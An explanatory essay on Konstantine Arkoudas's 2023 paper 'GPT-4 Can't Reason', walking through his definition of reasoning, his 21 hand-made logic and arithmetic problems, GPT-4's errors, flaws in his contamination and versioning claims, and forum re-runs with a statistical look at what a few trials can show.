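# Konstantine Arkoudas's "GPT-4 Can't Reason" (2023) and the replies to it

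## What did Arkoudas claim, and how did he test it?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI released it in March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That summer, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 short problems in logic, arithmetic, common sense and related subjects. He published the conversations and his analysis in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023), reporting that GPT-4 solved none of the problems and concluding that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning". Some readers tried the problems and got different answers. The dispute that followed, mostly on forums and blogs, was about how he had tested GPT-4 and how much one could conclude from so few problems.

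### The author and the paper

Arkoudas had worked on reasoning and proof long before ChatGPT. According to *Konstantine Arkoudas*, a profile by KInIT, the Slovak research institute he advises, he earned his doctorate at the MIT AI Lab, spent seven years at Bloomberg and then led language-understanding teams at Amazon. He wrote the paper while at the company Dyania Health. He also co-wrote *Fundamental proof methods in computer science* (Arkoudas and Musser, 2017), a textbook of more than 900 pages that teaches students to read and write proofs using a computer language called Athena.

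Arkoudas sent the paper to arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 21 July 2023 and replaced it with a revised version on 10 August. Another server, Preprints.org, posted *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) on 2 August and a second version on 7 August. The introductions of the two Preprints.org versions differ only in corrected spellings, and both give a score of 0 out of 21.

"GPT-4 Can't Reason" follows up a commentary on ChatGPT that Arkoudas wrote in January 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not yet been released. *Philosophy & Technology* published a version of the commentary later that year as *ChatGPT is no Stochastic Parrot* (Arkoudas, 2023). Some critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without any grasp of what they mean. Arkoudas held that the label no longer fitted. He thought that such systems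 build genuine abstractions and can be creative, but that their limitations in reasoning were much more severe than people commonly believed. He was therefore not a general sceptic about language models when he tested GPT-4. He called it a very substantial improvement, and the open question was whether the improvement extended to reasoning. Two of the 21 problems in the GPT-4 paper, one about scheduling and one about seating, come straight from the January commentary.

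### What counts as reasoning

For Arkoudas, reasoning means making arguments and, more importantly, justifying them. An argument has premises, which are taken as given, and a conclusion drawn from them. The premises *entail* the conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. For example, "everyone in the choir can read music" and "Dana cannot read music" together entail that Dana is not in the choir, whatever else is true of Dana or the choir.

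A *proof* establishes an entailment through steps that can each lead only from truths to truths. The proof in the choir example starts by supposing that Dana is in the choir. By the first premise, Dana can then read music. This contradicts the second premise, so Dana is not in the choir.

A *countermodel* shows that an entailment fails because it makes the premises true and the conclusion false. In logic, a "model" is an interpretation that makes given sentences true, which is unrelated to a language model. For example, the premises that everyone in the choir can read music and that Dana is not in the choir do not entail that Dana cannot read music. Dana could be a pianist who reads music but has never joined the choir, and that one case shows that the argument is invalid. A proof has to cover every possible situation, so a few favourable examples are not enough.

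The definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily call reasoning. Someone who sees a plumber's van in the neighbours' drive may conclude that the neighbours are having work done, but they might have bought the van or have a plumber for a friend. Arkoudas sets aside guesses of this kind, along with generalisation from past cases, and tests deduction, which has clear standards of right and wrong.

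In another respect, Arkoudas defines reasoning broadly. He includes the search for models and also computation, since on his account 1405 × 1421 = 1,996,505 is a conclusion that follows from the definition of multiplication. He also tests counting, although he regards counting objects one by one as something a capable reasoner must be able to do, not necessarily as reasoning. A reader who considers arithmetic and counting separate from reasoning will therefore find somewhat fewer than 21 tests of reasoning in the paper.

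### Why theory could not settle the matter

Arkoudas concludes on mathematical grounds that no language model, however large or well trained, will ever be able to solve every reasoning problem. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine for every argument in that logic whether the premises entail the conclusion. A language model is an algorithm, so the limit applies to it. In a simpler logic, where arguments consist only of whole sentences joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", an algorithm can check every combination of true and false, but each further sentence doubles the number of combinations, and 30 sentences already give more than a billion. The classes of problem that a computer can always solve quickly are rarely expressive enough to be of much use.

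He then concedes that this leaves open whether GPT-4 can reason. Problems that are intractable in the worst case are often manageable in practice, because real instances have a structure that clever algorithms can exploit. Automatic theorem provers depend on this. People are not perfect reasoners either, and do not seem to follow any one algorithm. So he asks whether GPT-4 meets a more modest standard, the reasoning ability of a well-trained engineer of average intelligence.

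He finds it implausible that a system built on a language model could meet even that standard. People explore, conjecture, refute, invent new concepts and go back to whoever posed the problem, and none of this looks like predicting the next word. But he holds that comparing a system's performance with an engineer's depends only on its solutions, not on how it reaches them. Whether a system meets the standard is therefore an empirical question, to be settled by questioning each system individually. The complexity results apply to every theorem prover as much as to GPT-4, and his verdict rests only on the 21 conversations.

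### The case for hand-made problems

Researchers usually measure such an ability with a benchmark, a large fixed set of questions that yields a score. Arkoudas gives several reasons for not using one. The best known is data contamination. If a test question or a close variant of it was in the training data, the model may answer correctly from memory. OpenAI had checked for this by searching the training data for fragments of its test questions, but it used only three random 50-character fragments from each question. Such a search misses a question that appears in the data in other words. Arkoudas writes that he made up most of his problems from scratch and altered the rest to make them harder to recognise. He claims that contamination "can be ruled out conclusively".

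That claim is too strong. Arkoudas says he made up one of the 21 problems, a puzzle about who killed Aunt Agatha in Dreadbury Mansion. But Ramezani and Colton, in *Solving Mutilated Problems*, give the same puzzle in nearly the same words. They take it from TPTP, a public library of test problems for theorem provers, and trace it to Pelletier's *Seventy-five problems for testing automatic theorem provers* (1986). Another problem, about the correctness of a small compiler, comes from Arkoudas's own textbook, as he notes, and he supposes that GPT-4 had seen similar proofs in training. The error does little harm to his conclusion, though. Contamination would ordinarily make a system look better than it is, so a failure on a familiar puzzle counts against GPT-4 at least as much as a failure on a new one.

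His next reason is that almost all reasoning benchmarks use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, because a machine can mark the answers. A system may then pick the right answer for a wrong reason, for instance by reacting to cue words such as "not". TPTP's *The Question and Answer* records how Bard, a chatbot from Google, answered the Aunt Agatha puzzle. Bard correctly concluded that Agatha killed herself, which would have earned full marks on a multiple-choice test, but it made a mistake on the way. From the premise that no one hates everyone, it inferred that the butler does not hate Agatha. This does not follow, and it is also false, because Agatha hates everyone except the butler, herself included, and the butler hates everyone she hates.

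For this reason Arkoudas thinks reasoning can't be properly assessed without asking for an explanation and reading it. Automatic measures that compare an answer's wording with a reference text don't work for this, because two proofs can share most of their words and differ in the one step that matters. He also wants to see how a system responds when someone points out an error, so most of his tests are conversations in which he questions a particular step and asks for a repair. All this has to be done by hand, and he accepts that it is not feasible at scale. He considers a good benchmark very demanding to build, since it would need to be original, large, varied and of uniformly high quality, and even then he doubts that a few numbers would be very informative. The drawback of his method is that 21 conversations, each steered by his own follow-up questions, cannot yield a reliable error rate.

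### Slips, competence and the two theses

Arkoudas gives two replies to the objection that people make mistakes too, and nobody concludes that people cannot reason. First, he doubts that untrained people reason well, and compares them to people singing in the shower, most of whom could learn to sing properly but few of whom have. Second, he distinguishes slips from a lack of competence. People make slips when they are careless or tired, and promptly correct them. Errors that persist under repeated questioning, and that involve notions as basic as entailment or set membership, show that the person lacks the concepts. He thinks GPT-4's errors are of this second kind.

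Arkoudas's own paper defines entailment correctly in the main text, but a footnote that restates the definition in terms of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) gets it backwards. There, he describes the worlds in which all the premises hold as a *superset* of those in which the conclusion holds, when they should be a subset. The rest of the paper shows that he understands entailment, so a sensible reader would treat the footnote as a slip. He does not let GPT-4's good answers offset its bad ones in this way. If a person made the same mistakes and also gave impeccable answers elsewhere, he writes, he would suspect memorisation or cheating. The difference has to be whether the error persists after correction, so his argument depends more on the follow-up questions than on the score.

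Near the end of the paper, Arkoudas distinguishes two possible meanings of "GPT-4 can reason". The weak thesis is that GPT-4 reasons as well as an average human. The strong thesis is that it reasons well enough to serve as an off-the-shelf component in science, medicine and engineering. He holds that his evidence refutes both.

The two theses need different evidence. A few persistent failures on elementary problems count heavily against the strong thesis, because a component of that kind has to be right practically every time. The weak thesis compares GPT-4 with people, but Arkoudas did not test any human subjects on the problems and relies on his own judgement of what people find easy. The comparison is also unclear, since "an average human reasoner" could mean an average person, whose reasoning he rates poorly, or an average person with training. Even if both theses are false, the title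 does not follow, because a system could reason worse than most people, and far too unreliably for engineering, and still reason to some degree. The claim that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable" of reasoning depends on the further claim that it lacks the basic concepts altogether.

### Sampling and model versions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it usually samples one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early in an answer can lead to a different argument and result, so one transcript shows an answer GPT-4 can give, but measuring how often it gives that answer requires repeated runs. Arkoudas acknowledges before presenting his transcripts that "it's conceivable that for a given example GPT-4 might generate a different output". He says that in his experience the errors "tend to be robust", but he does not report how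 many times he ran each problem.

OpenAI also changed GPT-4 during 2023. Programmers could request a fixed release by its date, such as gpt-4-0314 from March or gpt-4-0613 from June, while the ChatGPT website served whatever version was current. Arkoudas mentions in a footnote that different versions might come into use at any time, but he names no version and dates none of the conversations. Both releases are older than his paper, so his transcripts could come from either release or both. A reader who got a different answer in August could not tell whether chance or an update was responsible. By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which tested whether language models could keep track of a person's false beliefs, identified the systems by month, as in "ChatGPT-4 (from June 2023)".

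## What did GPT-4 get wrong on the 21 problems?

Arkoudas groups his problems under 17 headings. Counting and quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") have two problems each, and spatial reasoning has three. The table gives GPT-4's first answer to each problem, before any follow-up questions.

| Problem | Right answer | GPT-4's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 1405 by 1421 | 1,996,505 | 1,996,025 |
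| Count the negation signs in front of a letter | 27 | 28 |
| Of five greetings, three came from someone else. How many came from the user? | 2 | 4 |
| Mable had a pulse at 9 am and died at 11 pm. Was she alive at noon? | Yes | Impossible to say definitively |
| Find a case where P implies Q, *a* is P, and *a* is not Q | None exists | Offers one |
| Can "every P is Q", "something is P" and "something is not Q" all be true? | Yes | No |
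| Is "everything is P if and only if everything is Q" equivalent to "each thing is P if and only if it is Q"? | No | Yes, with a "proof" |
| Colour a six-vertex graph with two colours | Impossible | Offers a colouring |
| How many subsets of a set of 11 even numbers add up to 37? | 0 | 4 |
| Is the domain of the intersection of two relations always the intersection of their domains? | No | Yes, with a "proof" |
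| How many ways are there to schedule four tasks under two conditions? | 9 | 4 |
| Prove or disprove: nobody shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves | Provable | Depends on further information |
| In a stack of five blocks, must a green block sit on a non-green one? | Yes | Cannot be settled |
| Looking from South Dakota towards Texas, on which side is Boston? | Left | Right |
| Arrange five pieces of furniture on a 3 × 3 grid under five conditions | Several arrangements work | One that breaks a condition |
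| Five people sit in a row under three conditions. Where is the fifth person? | Second or fourth seat | Middle seat |
| When did Nancy and Tom get to work? | Nancy 8:40–8:50, Tom 9:00–9:10 | Both 8:50–9:00 |
| Who killed Aunt Agatha? | Agatha | The butler |
| Which cards test the rule "if a multiple of 4, then yellow on the back"? | 16, red, green | 16, yellow, 50, 30 |
| When can the joint entropy of several variables exceed the sum of their separate entropies? | Never | When they depend on one another |
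| Is a small compiler correct? | Yes | Yes, with an invalid proof |

If only yes-or-no answers were graded, GPT-4 would have earned one mark, for the compiler problem. Arkoudas gives it none because he asked for a proof, and GPT-4's proof fails.

Most of the right answers are easy to check. In the scheduling problem, task 2 must come before task 4, and if task 1 comes before task 3, then task 4 must come last. Three valid schedules put task 1 before task 3, because task 4 is then fixed in last place. Six put task 3 before task 1, because the only remaining condition is that task 2 comes before task 4. GPT-4 listed four of these nine schedules. Arkoudas suggested the missing five one at a time, and GPT-4 accepted each. The list was then complete, but when he asked whether there were any others, GPT-4 gave wrong schedules.

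The furniture problem requires, among other things, that nothing be to the right of E, that D be above all the others and that D and E be adjacent. GPT-4 put D and E side by side in the top row, with C further right at the bottom. Arkoudas allows that this might pass if "to the right of" applied only within a row, but it would still fail because D is level with E. A valid arrangement has D in the top right corner, E directly below it, B in the centre, A at the bottom left and C at the bottom right. After many failed attempts, GPT-4 answered that no arrangement was possible. Its reasoning required E to be in the top row to be next to D, which left out the cell below D.

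### Colouring a graph

A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). Colouring a graph means giving each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Arkoudas described a graph with six vertices, numbered 0 to 5, and 12 edges, and told GPT-4 to colour it red and green. Vertices 0, 2 and 4 are all joined to one another, so those three alone need three colours.

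Three colours are enough for the graph, and there is only one way to group the vertices. The graph has six vertices and all 15 possible edges except 0–5, 1–4 and 2–3. Two vertices can share a colour only if they form one of these pairs, so each colour can cover at most two vertices. Covering all six with three colours therefore requires the groups {0,5}, {1,4} and {2,3}.

GPT-4 began, "This undirected graph is complete", meaning that an edge joins every vertex to every other. That is false, and if it were true the graph would need six colours. GPT-4 nevertheless coloured the vertices alternately red and green. Arkoudas pointed out that vertices 0 and 2 were adjacent and both red. GPT-4 then made 0 and 3 red, although they are adjacent too, and on its next attempt it repeated the original colouring.

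Arkoudas then allowed a third colour. GPT-4 repeated that the graph was complete and gave a three-colour solution in which vertices 0 and 3 were again both red. Its last attempt used one colour for 0 and 4, another for 1 and 3, and the third for 2 and 5, which is invalid because the vertices in each pair are adjacent.

### Five blocks

Arkoudas told GPT-4 that in a stack of five blocks, the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. He asked it to prove or disprove that some green block sits directly on a non-green one.

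The third block's colour is unknown, but it is either green or not. If it is green, it sits on the fourth block, which isn't green. If it isn't green, the second block, which is green, sits on it. The conclusion is therefore true in both cases, since a green block sits directly on one that isn't green.

GPT-4 tried two of the eight ways to fill in the missing colours. In one, the third block was not green, and GPT-4 correctly found that the conclusion held. In the other, the first, third and fifth blocks were all green, and GPT-4 said that the conclusion failed, overlooking the third block on top of the fourth. It decided that the conclusion could be neither proved nor disproved. When Arkoudas pointed to the third block, GPT-4 agreed and said that the conclusion was now proved. Two examples are not a proof, but these two could have led to one by showing that the conclusion holds whether or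 not the third block is green. GPT-4 never said that this was the difference that mattered between them.

Arkoudas also finds a contradiction in the first answer. He argues that if GPT-4 really had found an arrangement in which the conclusion failed, it had disproved the claim and should have answered that way. This criticism is weaker than the others, because a single counterexample shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, not that it is false of the actual stack. "Neither proved nor disproved" would have been a reasonable answer if GPT-4 had found a valid counterexample, but it had not.

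### The two commutes

Nancy's commute takes 30 to 40 minutes and Tom's takes 40 to 50. Last Friday Nancy left home between 8:10 and 8:20, and Tom arrived at work between 8:50 and 9:10. Nancy arrived at work up to 20 minutes after Tom left home. The question is what follows about their arrival times.

Going by her own figures alone, Nancy arrived between 8:40 and 9:00. Tom arrived by 9:10 after a journey of at least 40 minutes, so he left by 8:30. Nancy arrived within 20 minutes of his departure, so she was there by 8:50. Because she arrived no earlier than 8:40, the same 20-minute limit means Tom left no earlier than 8:20 and arrived no earlier than 9:00. Nancy therefore arrived between 8:40 and 8:50, and Tom between 9:00 and 9:10.

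GPT-4 summarised the facts correctly but then used Nancy's departure times for Tom as well. It concluded that both arrived between 8:50 and 9:00, which is impossible. Those times overlap with the right ones only if Nancy arrived at exactly 8:50 and Tom at exactly 9:00, and in that case Tom would have left by 8:20, too long before Nancy arrived.

Arkoudas then offered a countermodel, with Tom travelling from 8:30 to 9:10 and Nancy from 8:15 to 8:45. GPT-4 rejected it on the ground that Nancy would arrive "exactly 30 minutes after Tom left home", but the gap is 15 minutes. GPT-4 accepted the example once he had done the subtraction for it, but did not go back and work out the right times.

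### Aunt Agatha's death

Agatha, the butler and Charles are the only people who live in Dreadbury Mansion, and one of them killed her. The other premises are:

- A killer always hates the victim and is never richer than the victim.
- Charles hates no one whom Agatha hates.
- Agatha hates everyone except the butler, and she is not the butler.
- The butler hates everyone who is not richer than Agatha, and everyone whom Agatha hates.
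- No one hates everyone.

Agatha hates everyone except the butler, including herself, so Charles does not hate her and cannot be the killer. The butler hates everyone Agatha hates, which is everyone but himself. No one hates everyone, so he does not hate himself. But he hates everyone who is not richer than Agatha, so he must be richer than she is. A killer is never richer than the victim, so the butler is not the killer either, which leaves only Agatha.

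GPT-4 ruled out Charles by the right argument, but it wrongly inferred from the last premise that Agatha does not hate herself, having already said, correctly, that she does. The premise requires only that there be someone she does not hate, and she does not hate the butler. When Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to justify the step, it replied that she would count as hating everyone "despite the one exception". He explained the error and GPT-4 agreed, but a few answers later it again ruled out Agatha on the ground that she did not hate herself.

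Arkoudas next told GPT-4 that the butler must be richer than Agatha. It replied "You're correct, and I apologize for the oversight", but then concluded that the butler was poorer. After another correction, it answered that the two were equally rich. It eventually described the butler as richer but still named him as the killer, which contradicts the premises.

### Patterns in the errors

Arkoudas calls "internal inconsistency" a recurrent theme. It appears even in the simplest logic problem, which asks for a case where P implies Q, *a* is P and *a* is not Q. GPT-4 used "even" for P, "positive" for Q and −2 for *a*. It wrote that the implication "is not universally true", but a few lines later counted it as satisfied. In the card problem, it turned over 50 and 30 in case they were yellow on the back, as if the rule were that *only* multiples of 4 are yellow. That reading also requires turning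 over 23, but GPT-4 wrote that the colour behind 23 did not matter.

In the Boston conversation, GPT-4 contradicted itself within one paragraph. It wrote that Boston is "at a higher latitude" than the middle of South Dakota, gave latitudes of 42.36 degrees for Boston and 44.37 for Pierre, the state capital, and then concluded that Boston is not at a higher latitude. It also wrote that the direction to Boston is slightly north of due east because of the curve of the Earth. Arkoudas treats this as another error, but it is partly right, because the shortest route from Pierre to Boston starts a few degrees north of east even though Boston is further south.

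GPT-4 also repeated errors after admitting them, which Arkoudas calls "incorrigibility". In the subset problem, it wrote a short, correct program to count the subsets. The program would print 0, but GPT-4 gave the output as 4 and, when asked for the four subsets, listed sets containing 9, 21, 27 and 35. None of these numbers is in the original set. It apologised and offered new sets containing 1, 15, 27 and 29, wrongly claiming that they "do not include any elements that are not in the original set". After several more corrections it used only permitted numbers, but the sets added up to the wrong totals (36, 36 and 38).

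GPT-4 also got the second quantifier problem wrong. It "proved" that if "everything is P" is true if and only if "everything is Q" is true, then each thing is P if and only if it is Q. A counterexample shows that this is false. "All whole numbers are even" and "all whole numbers are odd" are both false, so each is true if and only if the other is, yet it is not true that each whole number is even if and only if it is odd. GPT-4's proof assumed that an arbitrary thing is P and inferred that everything is P. When Arkoudas questioned this, GPT-4 conceded that the inference was wrong and that its proof had failed. He asked it to prove or disprove the claim, and it gave a new proof with the same mistake.

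Arkoudas also found GPT-4 reciting facts that it then failed to apply. Entropy measures uncertainty. Two independent tosses of a fair coin have twice the entropy of one, but if the second coin always copies the first, the pair is no more uncertain than a single toss. Dependence between variables can therefore only lower their joint entropy. GPT-4 wrote out the correct inequality:

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)

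GPT-4 added, also correctly, that the two sides are equal exactly when the variables are independent. But in the next sentence it concluded that the left side can exceed the right "if and only if there is some dependency between the random variables". Similarly, when Arkoudas asked it separately about complete graphs, it answered that a complete graph with *n* vertices needs *n* colours, which rules out its own two-colour solution.

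GPT-4 chose the right method for the compiler proof, induction, but made basic mistakes in carrying it out. The compiler turns an expression such as 5 − 3 into instructions for a simple machine that keeps its numbers in a stack. Induction here means assuming that the compiler handles the parts of an expression correctly and showing that it then handles the whole correctly. But the claim to be proved is about a machine that starts with an empty stack, and when the machine reaches the second part of an expression, the stack already holds the result of the first. The proof works only for a more general claim about any starting stack. Arkoudas accepts that this claim is hard to find. He is more troubled that GPT-4 kept putting a number where the definitions require a stack, even after he explained the error. He also tried a faulty compiler that handles the two parts in the opposite order, so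 that 5 − 3 comes out as −2, and GPT-4 "proved" that one correct too.

Arkoudas's claim that GPT-4 lacks basic concepts depends on errors that persist after correction, and these appear in fewer than half of the problems. He prints no correction for six of the 21: the multiplication, the negation signs, the greetings, Mable, the first quantifier problem and the cards. He repeated the negation problem several times and told GPT-4 to count carefully, but the answers varied widely and included 50 and 54. GPT-4 corrected its conclusion on three more problems (Boston, entropy and the domains of relations) after he identified the mistake, though his questions came close to giving it the answer. In seven, the same error clearly returned after correction: the simplest logic problem, the second quantifier problem, the graph, the subsets, the furniture, Agatha and the compiler. The results in the other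 five were mixed. The seven conversations with recurring errors are the best evidence for his diagnosis, while the other failures mostly add to the number of wrong answers and do less to explain them.

### Where the problems came from

The Agatha puzzle and the compiler already undermine Arkoudas's claim to have ruled out contamination. The commute problem also has a published source, Planken's *Temporal Reasoning Problems and Algorithms for Solving Them* (2007), which includes the solution. Planken tells the same story about two men called John and Fred, with the same journey times and 20-minute condition, but every clock time is an hour earlier. Planken works out that John arrived between 7:40 and 7:50, and Fred at 8:00 at the earliest. Adding an hour to these times gives the answer to Arkoudas's problem.

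Arkoudas cites Planken's survey in a footnote, but only for the general class of problem, in which each condition limits the time between two events, and does not say that the example comes from there. Planken in turn adapted the example from *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991), where John may also take the bus and Fred may also drive himself. Dechter and colleagues find the same arrival times as Planken when John drives and Fred shares a car.

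Arkoudas's commute problem changes the names and moves the clock forward an hour, which would prevent a text search from finding a match. But by the standard he applies to OpenAI's checks, those changes are not enough, because the problem is still, in his words, "an essentially equivalent variant with a different surface formulation".

The scheduling and seating puzzles from Arkoudas's January 2023 commentary are less likely to have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's stated knowledge cutoff in the Boston conversation is September 2021, more than a year before he wrote the commentary. The published versions of the Agatha, commute and compiler problems are all older than the cutoff, so he could not rule out that GPT-4 had been trained on them.

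The failures still count, because GPT-4 missed the published answers to both the Agatha and commute problems. The origin of the problems matters more where GPT-4 did something right. Arkoudas may well be right that it approached the compiler proof sensibly because it had seen similar ones, but he also says he has excluded that kind of prior exposure. Without knowing what was in the training data, he cannot tell from the transcript whether GPT-4 remembered how to begin the proof or worked it out.

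## Did the failures reproduce, and what could 21 problems show?

In August 2023, readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, tried some of Arkoudas's prompts on GPT-4. One user, owenversteeg, tried five problems on the ordinary ChatGPT website without extra instructions and reported that GPT-4 got all five right. It then failed a sixth, the card task. Other users replied with their own results, most of which were worse.

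| User | Prompt | Reported result | What the user posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| owenversteeg | Boston, Mable, five blocks, commutes, entropy | All five right | The prompts |
| owenversteeg | Cards | Wrong | The prompt |
| staticman2 | Mable, with two set-ups | First "no information" about noon, then probably alive | Both answers |
| d0mine | Boston | Wrong side | Part of the conversation |
| benlivengood | Is the number of negation signs (27) odd or even? Ten sessions | 24 once, 25 once, 26 five times, 27 three times | The prompt and the numbers |
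| flimsypremise | Several prompts with altered details | All wrong | One multiplication |

Nobody can check the five passes without GPT-4's answers. On the commute problem, for instance, GPT-4 might have answered that Nancy arrived between 8:40 and 9:00 and Tom between 8:50 and 9:10. That is true and looks like a solution, so a busy reader could easily have marked it right, even though it ignores the condition that links the two journeys.

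The Mable answers are similarly hard to mark. The user staticman2 reached GPT-4 through another website, nat.dev, and at first gave it no system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question). GPT-4 answered that Mable was alive at 9 am and 7 pm but said it had no information about noon. With the system prompt "A helpful assistant who is good at reasoning", it answered that one could reasonably assume she was alive at noon, though not with absolute certainty. The second answer is better, but it still isn't the plain yes that Arkoudas wanted.

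Some readers defended GPT-4's hedge. antonvs suggested that Mable might have died before noon and been resuscitated, and eschneider wrote, "I died once, and it got better". Arkoudas treats it as background knowledge that dead people stay dead. AstralStorm proposed asking GPT-4 to explain how she could have been dead at noon, but no one replied with a result. If GPT-4 had described a resuscitation, its caution would have had a reason behind it.

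GPT-4 told d0mine that Boston would be on the right because it lies to the east. When d0mine asked where east is for someone facing north, GPT-4 again answered "right", this time correctly. Another user, lsaferite, got the same wrong answer about Boston from Anthropic's language model, Claude. Claude switched to the left after being told only that it was wrong, but with just two possible answers, that was enough to identify the right one.

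Only benlivengood reported each answer from a stated number of runs. The prompt asked whether the number of negations was odd or even and warned GPT-4 against off-by-one errors. In ten new sessions, GPT-4 counted the negations correctly three times. It got odd or even right four times, because one of its wrong counts, 25, was also odd. The answers varied less than the ones Arkoudas got, which included 50 and 54, but the failure clearly reproduced.

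### Why the results differed

benlivengood argued that, with a success rate of 30%, it was no surprise that one reader out of many got several problems right. But at 30% per problem, the chance of five passes in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, so such a result would be expected only if hundreds of readers had tried the same five problems. GPT-4 was probably better at those five than at counting negation signs.

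Chance alone is also unlikely to explain why Arkoudas saw five failures where owenversteeg saw five passes. Suppose that both used the same system and each reported a single run of each problem. If GPT-4 solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that the first run fails and the second succeeds is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. For five problems the chance is at most (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Something else probably contributed. Arkoudas may have picked problems he had already seen GPT-4 fail, OpenAI may have changed the system between the two tests, or owenversteeg may have marked more generously.

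The user owenversteeg suspected that Arkoudas had used GPT-3.5 by mistake. That is harder to believe, because three other users got similar errors from what they identified as GPT-4.

A more common complaint was that the paper does not name the model version. A user called dereg wrote that anyone seriously evaluating GPT-4 would have used OpenAI's API with a fixed release, because the default model on the ChatGPT website varied so much in quality. Another user, whimsicalism, doubted that the website ran a different model from the June release and attributed the variation to settings. dereg replied by citing an OpenAI employee's statement that the models in ChatGPT were always changing. Neither user posted a side-by-side comparison.

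The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the re-runs, because none of the users in the table named a dated release. Their results therefore can't show whether the version made the difference. YeGoblynQueenne objected that for years people had responded to every bad result by blaming an old model. Naming the release would have been Arkoudas's best protection against that response, since anyone could then have tested the same one.

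Several readers suspected that OpenAI had seen the paper and fixed the answers, so flimsypremise altered the prompts. The one example posted asked GPT-4 to pick two numbers between 123 and 9876 and multiply them. It gave 1728 × 2359 as 4,076,992, but the product is 4,076,352. GPT-4 chooses the numbers in Arkoudas's version too, so this was a new run of the same problem with a wider range, and owenversteeg had not tried that problem. As lukev pointed out, a language model does not learn from conversations as they happen, so OpenAI would have had to put the problems into later training. A deliberate fix would also have been oddly incomplete, because GPT-4 still failed the card and negation-sign problems, and d0mine got the old error on the Boston problem, one of those OpenAI had supposedly fixed.

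### Was it the prompting?

The commenter dereg wrote that "the author is bad at prompting" and held that better prompts produce better reasoning. FormerBandmate said this sounded like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues. The most practical version of this objection came from notahacker, who argued that a user who has to notice the error before fixing the prompt already knows the answer, and that the fix doesn't help people who don't. In response, dragonwriter distinguished adjusting a prompt until it yields one particular answer from finding a prompt that helps with a whole class of problems.

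staticman2's system prompt was general and contained no hint about Mable. The answer improved, but each set-up was run only once, so that could be luck. Careful wording helped much less with counting negation signs. GPT-4 miscounted them in most sessions despite benlivengood's warning, and Arkoudas had also told it to take its time and count carefully.

People often recommend asking a language model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. Some of Arkoudas's prompts come close to this. He asks for a detailed proof in the Agatha puzzle and an explanation in the blocks problem. But GPT-4 began its blocks answer with a verdict and then defended it, so the explanation came too late to help. The objection that he should have asked for the reasoning first has some force there, but less in the Agatha and commute problems, where GPT-4 went through the premises first and still reached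 a false conclusion.

Another remedy is to ask many times and take the most common answer. If GPT-4 were right 51% of the time on a question with two possible answers, tornato7 argued, the majority of 10,000 runs would be right at least 97% of the time, a figure that is correct if the runs are independent. Mehmet Oguz Derin recommended self-consistency, a published method of this kind, in a comment on *LLMs can't reason?* (2023), a Language Log post about the paper. But voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. In benlivengood's ten sessions, the most common answer was 26, which was wrong, so a vote would have failed even though three sessions gave the right answer.

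### Counting and cards

According to tornato7, the negation problem was a bad question because counting isn't reasoning. GPT-4 handles text in chunks called tokens, which may not match the individual negation signs. When the prompt simply stated that *p* was negated 27 times, tornato7 reported, GPT-4 worked out the result every time. Arkoudas partly agrees about counting, and 19 problems remain without his two counting problems.

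In reply, benlivengood tried a problem that does not depend on counting signs, asking for the remainder when the base-3 number 12101100102112 is divided by 2. Every power of 3 is odd, so a base-3 number is odd exactly when its digits add up to an odd number. These digits add up to 13, so the remainder is 1. GPT-4 made a mistake that tokens don't explain. It took the last digit as the remainder and answered 2, but division by 2 can only leave a remainder of 0 or 1.

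The card task has a different weakness, its ambiguous wording. Arkoudas asks which of seven cards to turn over to test the rule that "if a card is showing a multiple of 4", its other side is yellow. As owenversteeg noticed, "is showing" could mean "has face up". Only the 16 would then need turning, because it is the only multiple of 4 face up. On the usual reading, the rule also covers numbers on the hidden sides, so the red and green cards need turning too. In Arkoudas's transcript, GPT-4 chose 16, yellow, 50 and 30, which is wrong on both readings. Its choice in the re-run is unknown.

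The psychologist Peter Wason devised the original task, and people do badly on it. According to owenversteeg, who cited no source for the figures, Wason tested 36 statistics students at University College London and fewer than 10% got it right, which would mean three students at most. A reader in the same discussion, dtx1, also answered wrongly, proposing to turn only the multiples of 4, and Smaug123 explained how that could miss a card that breaks the rule.

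People do much better with a familiar social rule. In an example that owenversteeg took from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, and the cards show "16", "25", "drinking beer" and "drinking soda". Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logic is the same as in Arkoudas's version, where the red and green cards correspond to the 16-year-old.

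If so few people solve the abstract task, GPT-4's failure hardly distinguishes it from the average human reasoner of the weak thesis. cmrdporcupine suggested a possible difference, that you can walk a person through the error, whereas ChatGPT becomes more incoherent when questioned. That may be true of some of the other problems, but Arkoudas prints no follow-up questions for this one.

### What a few runs can show

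Suppose GPT-4 fails a problem in all of *n* fresh, independent runs. If its success rate on that problem is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out a success rate at the 95% level if it would give the observed result less than a 5% chance, so the highest rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
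| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A single failed run is therefore compatible with a system that solves the problem 19 times out of 20. By the same standard, owenversteeg's five passes rule out an average success rate below about 55% on those problems, if the marking was right. Even ten runs, the minimum that benlivengood thought every such study should report, give only a rough estimate. With benlivengood's three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%.

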